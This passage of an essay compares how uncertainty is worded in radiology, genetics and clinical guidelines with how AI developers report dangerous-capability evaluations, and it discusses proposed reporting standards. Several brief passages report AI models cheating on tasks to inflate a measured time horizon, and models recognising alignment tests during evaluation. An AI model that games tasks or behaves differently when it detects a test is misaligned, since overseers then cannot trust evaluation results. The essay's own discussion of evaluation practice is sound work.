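Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026), in *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, compared the wording of 983 reports from a Bangkok hospital with the patients' outcomes. One radiologist first sorted the reports by their conclusions and classed 152 as indeterminate because they used phrases such as "borderline", "possible" or "cannot be excluded". Two others then read those 152 without looking at the scans and judged how sure the original writer had been of appendicitis, counting anything under 10% as negative and anything over 90% as positive. They moved 33 reports to the negative group. Their agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

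| Group after rereading | Reports | Patients with appendicitis | Patients who had surgery for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 512 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| Indeterminate | 119 | 44.5% | 61.3% |
| Positive | 352 | 95.2% | 97.7% |

Only one of the 33 patients whose reports changed category had appendicitis, so the wording of those reports had expressed far more doubt than was justified.

The other 119 reports fairly described scans that were unclear. Of the patients in this group, 44.5% had appendicitis. Surgeons operated on 73 of them, and at least 20 of the 73 did not have it. The group made up an eighth of the reports but about half of all the unnecessary operations in the study. Better wording could not have prevented most of the group's unnecessary operations, because surgeons still had to decide whether to operate without a clear scan.

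Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues suggest that imprecise language may have led to some unnecessary surgery, but their figures give this little support. The 61.3% comes from the reports that stayed indeterminate after rereading. Of the 512 patients in the enlarged negative group, 16 had surgery, so at least 17 of the 33 patients with needlessly vague reports did not. Surgeons, who also had blood tests and could examine the patient, seem to have discounted much of the hedging.

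The researchers also tried replacing the radiologist's judgement with rules based on measurements such as the width of the appendix. One version put 46.1% of patients into two middle categories, "possible" and "probable", which the researchers considered a drawback. A radiologist could have cleared many of the "possible" patients. But 12.5% of the "possible" patients had appendicitis, compared with 70% of the "probable" ones. A surgeon might well watch the first group and operate on the second, but couldn't tell them apart if both were labelled "indeterminate".

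### Variants of uncertain significance

Geneticists who test for inherited cancer risk place each variant they find in one of five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic. "Likely" is supposed to mean more than 90% certain, so "uncertain significance" covers any variant with a 10% to 90% chance of causing disease.

Most uncertain variants stay uncertain for years. *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* examined ClinVar, a public database to which laboratories submit their classifications. Of 272,581 variants submitted as uncertain between January 2016 and July 2019, the submitters had reclassified only 0.95% by the end of that period. About three-quarters of the changes were towards benign and a quarter towards pathogenic. *The effects of genomic germline variant reclassification on clinical cancer care*, a longer study of patients at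 two sites in Southern California, found that laboratories had reclassified 17.3% of variants after a median of 3.55 years. Of those changes, 90.3% were downgrades, but the study included variants already in the pathogenic classes, which have little room for an upgrade.

So an uncertain variant that gets a new label usually turns out to be harmless. This doesn't mean that 75% or 90% of all uncertain variants are harmless, because laboratories reclassify the ones with new evidence. The pattern can also reverse. *How does re-classification of variants of unknown significance (VUS) impact the management of patients at risk for hereditary breast cancer?* reports that 13 uncertain variants in two well-known breast cancer genes moved toward harmful and 8 moved toward harmless. But the 8 were more common and affected 69 of the patients tested, compared with 31 for the 13 that moved toward harmful.

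American guidelines tell doctors not to base treatment on a genetic variant of uncertain significance, but some patients may do so anyway. *Influence of Variant of Uncertain Significance (VUS) Genetic Testing Results on Mastectomy Choice* (Nunez, Govind and colleagues, 2026) reports on 326 women in Miami who had cancer in one breast and could have had just the tumour removed. Of the 91 with an uncertain variant, 23 (25.3%) had both breasts removed, compared with 35 of the 235 (14.9%) whose test found nothing. After adjustment for age, stage and other factors, the odds of having both breasts removed were 2.2 times as high for women with an uncertain variant (95% interval 1.1 to 4.4).

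The paper's abstract gives the two percentages as 39.7% and 24.8%, so a doctor who read only the abstract would think the surgery was much more common than it was. In fact, 39.7% of the women who had both breasts removed had an uncertain variant, as did 24.8% of those who had only the tumour removed.

The study can't show that the variant caused the choice. Some women may have received their test results at a different stage of treatment, and seven of the eight women who had bilateral surgery with an uncertain variant in a breast cancer gene also had a significant family history of the disease. Two earlier studies that Nunez and colleagues cite found almost the same rates among women with uncertain variants, 24.1% and 22.6%, but no clear difference from women with negative results. Unusually few women with negative results in Miami chose the bigger operation. The uncertain result may have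 alarmed women, or it may just have failed to reassure them as a negative one would.

Other research is also divided. *Risk Tier, Variant Certainty, and Real-World Care Patterns* reviews studies on both sides and suggests that the effect depends on counselling, access to genetic expertise and how patients see uncertainty. At an Indian centre, *Spectrum and management of breast cancer patients with variant of uncertain significance* found uncertain variants in 89 of 236 patients, and doctors did not treat any of the 89 on that basis. But in *Prophylactic and Therapeutic Breast Conservation in BRCA1/2 Mutation Carriers*, one of three women with an uncertain variant chose a preventive mastectomy even though counsellors had told her the result was uninformative. An "uncertain" result does not tell a woman whether surgery is the safer choice.

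### GRADE and strong recommendations

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) separates two judgements that readers tend to merge. A guideline panel first rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. The panel then lowers the rating if the studies have serious flaws, if they disagree with each other, if they tested different patients or outcomes from the ones that matter, if their estimates are imprecise, or if unfavourable studies have probably gone unpublished. For example, if the only trials of a drug were in men under 60 and had wide confidence intervals, a panel assessing the drug for women over 80 might lower the rating one level for each problem, from high to low.

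The panel then decides separately whether to make a strong or conditional recommendation. This lets it recommend a treatment while saying it isn't sure the treatment works, which helps doctors who have to act before the evidence is good.

Guideline panels can make strong recommendations from low-certainty evidence, and they often do. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* examined a set of national guidelines containing 151 strong recommendations. Only 24 were based on high-certainty evidence. For 96 (63.6%), the evidence was of low or very low certainty or there were no studies.

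Some of these mismatches are reasonable. GRADE's guidance allows a strong recommendation on weak evidence when, for instance, the patient may otherwise die, or a treatment has doubtful benefits and definite harms. In five of the national guidelines, every strong recommendation had weak evidence or none. Three of those five dealt with emergencies such as severe bleeding during surgery, where researchers are unlikely to run a trial that leaves half the patients untreated.

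A strong recommendation based on weak evidence is a reason to check the panel's explanation. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations* did this for two groups of guidelines. Among guidelines that used GRADE, 91 of 104 such recommendations were appropriate, compared with 19 of 504 among guidelines for traditional Chinese medicine.

A panel's method also seems to affect how often it makes strong recommendations from weak evidence. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* examined guidelines from American medical societies. When cardiology panels had only low-quality evidence, those working by consensus made strong recommendations 58% of the time, compared with 38% for those following an evidence-based method. In oncology the figures were closer, at 32% and 27%. The panels may have covered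 different topics, so the method may not explain the whole gap. Even 38% is high, though, and a hurried doctor could easily take "strong" to describe the evidence.

### Hedging that protects the writer

Radiologists and sonographers sometimes write vague reports because they fear a lawsuit. Watkin-Bennett and White (2026), in *Sonographers' perspectives towards the increase in medico-legal litigation*, interviewed six people who perform ultrasound scans for Britain's National Health Service. All six said the fear of litigation affected their work, and many felt they had to use ambiguous language. One said, "If medical legal wasn't an issue, I would be more decisive". Six volunteers can't show how common this is, but they had little apparent reason to invent such an unflattering motive.

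*The rules of actionable reporting* (McCoubrie, 2026), written by a British radiologist, cites evidence that hedging does not protect radiologists from liability. McCoubrie distinguishes hedging from honest uncertainty, which he thinks radiologists should explain in the report much as they would to a colleague in person. Radiologists also face pressure to leave out doubt, because referring doctors are more likely to follow a recommendation that sounds unconditional.

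Even a stock phrase can signal doubt. Radiologists joke about colleagues who end every report with "clinical correlation required", which tells the referring doctor to compare the scan with the patient's symptoms. In the Bangkok study, such a phrase appeared in 32.8% of the indeterminate reports, 6.3% of the negative ones and 0.9% of the positive ones. If radiologists had added it only out of habit, it should have appeared about equally often in all three groups. The phrase did not, however, tell the surgeon what to look for.

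Warnings can also become routine. The American College of Radiology recommends that radiologists send alerts for findings at three levels of urgency, and McCoubrie cites a study in which 46% of emergency reports contained at least one such finding. A doctor who receives alerts with nearly half of all reports will start to ignore the alerts. McCoubrie adds that a radiologist who worries about blame may flag every abnormality.

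A hospital can check which hedges in its reports are justified by comparing the wording of each report with the final diagnosis. If a radiologist writes "appendicitis cannot be excluded" in 33 reports and one of those patients has it, "unlikely" would have been a better word. Appendicitis is usually confirmed or ruled out within days, but a geneticist who calls a variant uncertain may wait years to learn whether the doubt was justified, and the patient may have had surgery by then.

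## Proposals for reporting the uncertainty that remains

Each AI developer decides for itself how much doubt to publish and in what words. Developers have no equivalent of the phrase list that Memorial Sloan Kettering prints in its radiology reports. Since 2025, researchers, outside evaluators and some developers have proposed rules for this. Most are voluntary, but California and the European Union have written a few into law.

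### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the checklist that Reed and two co-authors later used to score the three spring 2025 reports. Under this proposal, the developer describes each chemical or biological test in its model report. The checklist was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

Many of the 28 criteria are bookkeeping, such as the number of questions and the exact version of the model. Others make the developer write down its doubts:

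- which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability
- how uncertain each score is, and how many times the testers ran the test
- what would falsify the overall conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance
- how well it expects models to do in the near future
- how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment
- any notable disagreement about what the results mean

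The last two items address problems that statistics can't reveal. If a company gave its biologists two days to read the results, the reader should know that. If a company has to report disagreement among its staff, it can't easily present a divided view as a shared conclusion.

A developer could complete every item on a reporting checklist and still overclaim in its summary. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, a 2026 article, therefore focuses on how developers put their evidence into words. It argues that readers must be able to see what the developer tested, what it compared the result with, which rule set the threshold, which safeguards were on, and what remains uncertain. Its main example is OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, which summarized mixed findings about persuasion with a single "medium" label.

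### Audit cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators publish an audit card stating who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Evaluators would also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They could publish the card separately or as part of a system card.

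The card would make it harder to mistake a light review for a thorough one, as people did with QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod safety case. It also has an entry for what would make the findings out of date, such as further training of the model. Anyone relying on a test of an earlier version would know to ask what had changed.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and early 2025. Thirteen gave no information about the testers' access, and 17 gave none about who had selected or paid them. Eighteen discussed limitations, but usually in general terms. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report could get full marks for the item on outside review by disclosing that it had none and explaining why.

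METR already reports part of what an audit card would contain. Jurkovic and colleagues opened their October review of Anthropic's Risk Report with two short statements, one on scope and access and one on redactions, so readers learn about Anthropic's veto before they reach any finding. An audit card would also list the computing credit METR has received from AI companies. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and an audit card would let readers check conditions like that one.

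### Error bars and budgets

Evaluators can report the number of questions, the number of runs and a margin of error, so that readers don't treat a small gap between two scores as real. Many researchers leave out the margin of error. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed studies of bias in AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of variability.

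The margin also has to suit the test. Suppose a model answers 60% of 200 questions correctly. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points either way. But suppose the questions come in 40 sets of five, each about one laboratory protocol, and the model gets all five right if it understands the protocol and all five wrong if it doesn't. The test then contains only 40 independent pieces of evidence, and the margin is about 15 points. A report that gives "60% ± 7" for such a test is wrong about its own uncertainty.

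Even a correct margin leaves out other errors, such as the effect of computing set-up that Anthropic measured in coding tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore recommends that reports also state the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the checks that evaluators made for misleading results. It gives several examples of how much these can matter:

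- In a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget.
- METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from cheating, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.
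- Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of samples, compared with none in a control condition.

OpenAI wants evaluators to call the score a lower bound when performance is still rising with the budget. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success.

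In its playbook, OpenAI advises the people who evaluate its own models and asks them to include at least one baseline run with its coding tool, Codex. It also advises them to test models harder, which tends to make the models look more dangerous, so the playbook seems unlikely to be an attempt to get gentler evaluations.

*Building strong safety evaluations*, which Anthropic published in November 2026, gives recommendations for designing, running and reporting tests. It begins by explaining that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". The longer phrase is better to publish because it prompts readers to ask who built the tests and what the tests left out. However, the recommendations are for propensity tests, so they don't directly address claims that a model cannot do something.

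### Results named in advance

Before running a test, a developer can write down which result would change its conclusion and give a dated copy to an outsider. This prevents the developer from choosing the standard after seeing the score. Anthropic did not do this before its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6.

None of the spring 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues scored named such a result either. The safety frameworks behind such reports have a related weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The companies' thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so no test result can contradict a claim that a model falls below them.

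Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that outside evaluators, working inside the company, try to verify or falsify them and report publicly. Apollo designed this for the risk of models scheming against their developers, and calls its principles a minimal starting point. The method depends on the developer making claims specific enough to test.

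### Words tied to numbers

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to lead their office, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

American intelligence agencies now have a standard scale, and so does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments.

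| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC) or almost no chance (US) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

Under such a system, the author of a risk report would have to choose a probability range before choosing a word, and one reader could no longer take a sentence to mean 5% while another took it to mean 40%. Anthropic's August Risk Report used "somewhat unlikely", which appears on neither scale, and "unlikely" and "very unlikely", which have different meanings on the two scales.

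Both scales would need several more steps at the bottom, such as "below 1 in 1,000", before a developer could use them for catastrophic risk. The lowest IPCC category includes both a 1-in-100 chance and a 1-in-a-million chance, and the lowest American one starts at 1%.

A scale that defines probability phrases doesn't help readers much when it's printed at the back of a document. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's phrases on members of the public, who read them as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even with the scale available. Readers did better when the sentence itself included the numbers, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)".

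Both systems also separate the probability of an event from the quality of the evidence. The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding by the strength of the evidence and how much experts agree. American analysts follow a rule against putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. For AI, Wilson and colleagues similarly recommend giving a probability range and rating the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. A decision-maker who reads "between 25% and 50%, on weak knowledge" can see that more research might narrow the range. Wilson and colleagues propose presenting these judgements in a one-page AI Risk Report Card, but they have not yet tested whether it helps readers.

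### What Europe and California require

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. For each such model, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report justifying why the risks are acceptable and giving the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification "would no longer hold". This is close to a legal duty to name in advance the results that would undermine a safety claim. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the assessment, such as "under-elicitation".

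Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026. Signatories have to publish only a summary of the report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so they can report a doubt to the regulator without the public learning of it.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't require error bars or a list of limitations, but it prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A company might break that rule if it published the unqualified claim "the model cannot do X" after its own staff had recorded serious doubts.

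Stelling and colleagues note that the law fines a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to violate.

### A claim rewritten

Suppose a developer gives its model 20 attempts to take over a practice network of ten computers, and all of them fail. It publishes this sentence: "The model cannot take over a company network." With the proposals above, the invented developer might write:

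> The model failed all 20 attempts to take over a practice network of ten computers. Its success rate on this network could be as high as 14% (95% upper bound), or 19% if we leave out six attempts in which a tool crashed. Our weakest assumption is that the model had a large enough budget, since it was still making progress when four attempts ended. One of our three reviewers, who read every transcript, disagrees with our conclusion and expects a larger budget to produce a success. For now, we treat the model as below our threshold. We will repair the tool, run 50 more attempts with ten times the budget, and publish the results by 1 March. A single success would reverse our decision.

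The rewritten claim covers one practice network because the developer tested only that one. The 19% figure comes from the 14 attempts in which the tools worked (1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.19). The reviewer's dissent is useful because it includes a reason that the developer or anyone with the transcripts can check.

The number of further attempts matters as well. If the model would succeed 5% of the time with the larger budget, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

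1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

With only five more attempts, that chance would be about 23%. The developer could then have sounded just as open to correction with little risk of being corrected. A promise to change one's mind is useful only if the test would probably produce the decisive result when the claim is false.

Some readers will think the developer should have waited for the 50 attempts before deciding anything, and they may be right. They could not have known from the original sentence that those attempts were still to come.

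The new version is far too long for a headline or an executive summary, but this sentence would fit: "The model failed all 20 attempts, but a success rate of up to 14% remains possible, and one of three reviewers disagrees with our conclusion."

### Secrecy

Doubts are hardest to publish in biology. A developer that announced its weakest assumption concerned a particular step in growing a virus would be telling an attacker where to focus. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading developers, recommends sharing biological findings more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so will not create hazards. It recommends normally making high-level findings public, except for any that confirm a specific new threat.

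Most of the proposals allow developers to withhold some details. Under STREAM, a developer that withholds a detail for security reasons can still meet the relevant criterion if a third party attests to it. Staufer and colleagues suggest redactions. SB 53 also permits redactions, including for trade secrets, but the developer must describe and justify them as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

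Anthropic's approach is to show confidential material to outside evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions. This protects secrets better than it informs readers, as METR's heavily redacted study of research speed showed in November. But the degree of uncertainty is seldom as sensitive as the details behind it. For example, publishing the sentence "Our reviewers put the chance that we are wrong at 10% to 30%" wouldn't help anyone make a weapon or copy a training method.

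### Precision, hedging and cost

A bound such as 14% can look more scientific than it is, so in the rewritten claim the weakest assumption comes directly after the number. Where nobody can defend a single number, a wide range rated "weak knowledge" is more honest than a precise figure, and still easier to challenge than the word "low".

Developers could instead add so many qualifications that no outcome could prove them wrong. This already happens, as in the system card that cheema criticised because the developer admitted test awareness without estimating its effect. A good caveat includes the estimated size of the effect, or at least its direction, and the finding that would settle the question.

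Evaluators could also track how often their predictions come true. One of STREAM's criteria covers predictions about near-term performance, which can be checked within months. If a company assigns a 90% probability to each of 50 such predictions, about 45 should come true. If only 30 do, readers will know to discount its next 90% forecast. Nobody can score a forecast about catastrophe this way, but a forecaster who is overconfident about benchmarks probably deserves less trust on catastrophe too.

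These proposals vary widely in cost. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer can fix some gaps by summarising a few details from the paper that introduced a test. Repeated attempts cost more, but not much by the standards of the industry. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost the UK AI Security Institute $168, so the 299 attempts needed to bring the upper bound below 1% would cost about $50,000. Trials with people cost millions and take months, so developers can't reasonably run one for every release, but they can report when they haven't run one.

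### Candour and criticism

Developers may also fear, with good reason, that admitting doubt will attract more criticism than keeping quiet. Reed and colleagues left out companies that had published too little to compare, so they publicly listed the failings of only those developers that had disclosed more.

Companies can also earn credit for candour. Mowshowitz, often a severe critic, was at first sceptical of Anthropic's Risk Reports but changed his mind. The August report contained alarming information that the company "did not have to disclose". His opinion of the company improved moderately, because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected to hear about all of them. However, he is only one reader, and an unusually patient one for a 186-page document. Headline writers may react differently.

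Scorers could make silence less advantageous by giving a zero to companies that publish nothing. Disclosure laws that apply to every large developer would do more, since no company could then avoid criticism by disclosing less than its rivals.

### Whether the proposals have changed anything

There is little direct evidence so far that these proposals have changed how developers report uncertainty. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve companies later did. This suggests that public pledges can lead companies to publish frameworks, but the pledges have done less to make the frameworks precise. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks a median score of 18% and found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

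Some changes in reporting match the proposals but may have other causes. Staufer and colleagues gave METR's January 2025 report no points for describing its access, whereas METR now puts a description of its access at the top of a review. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card groups tests by the threshold they bear on, which is part of what STREAM recommends. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the three companies' safety teams before publishing, so OpenAI at least knew of the complaint.

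Pressure from a named reviewer may work faster. In April 2026, a few weeks after METR sent Anthropic its draft objections to the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic published the raw answers to the next survey without following up on them.
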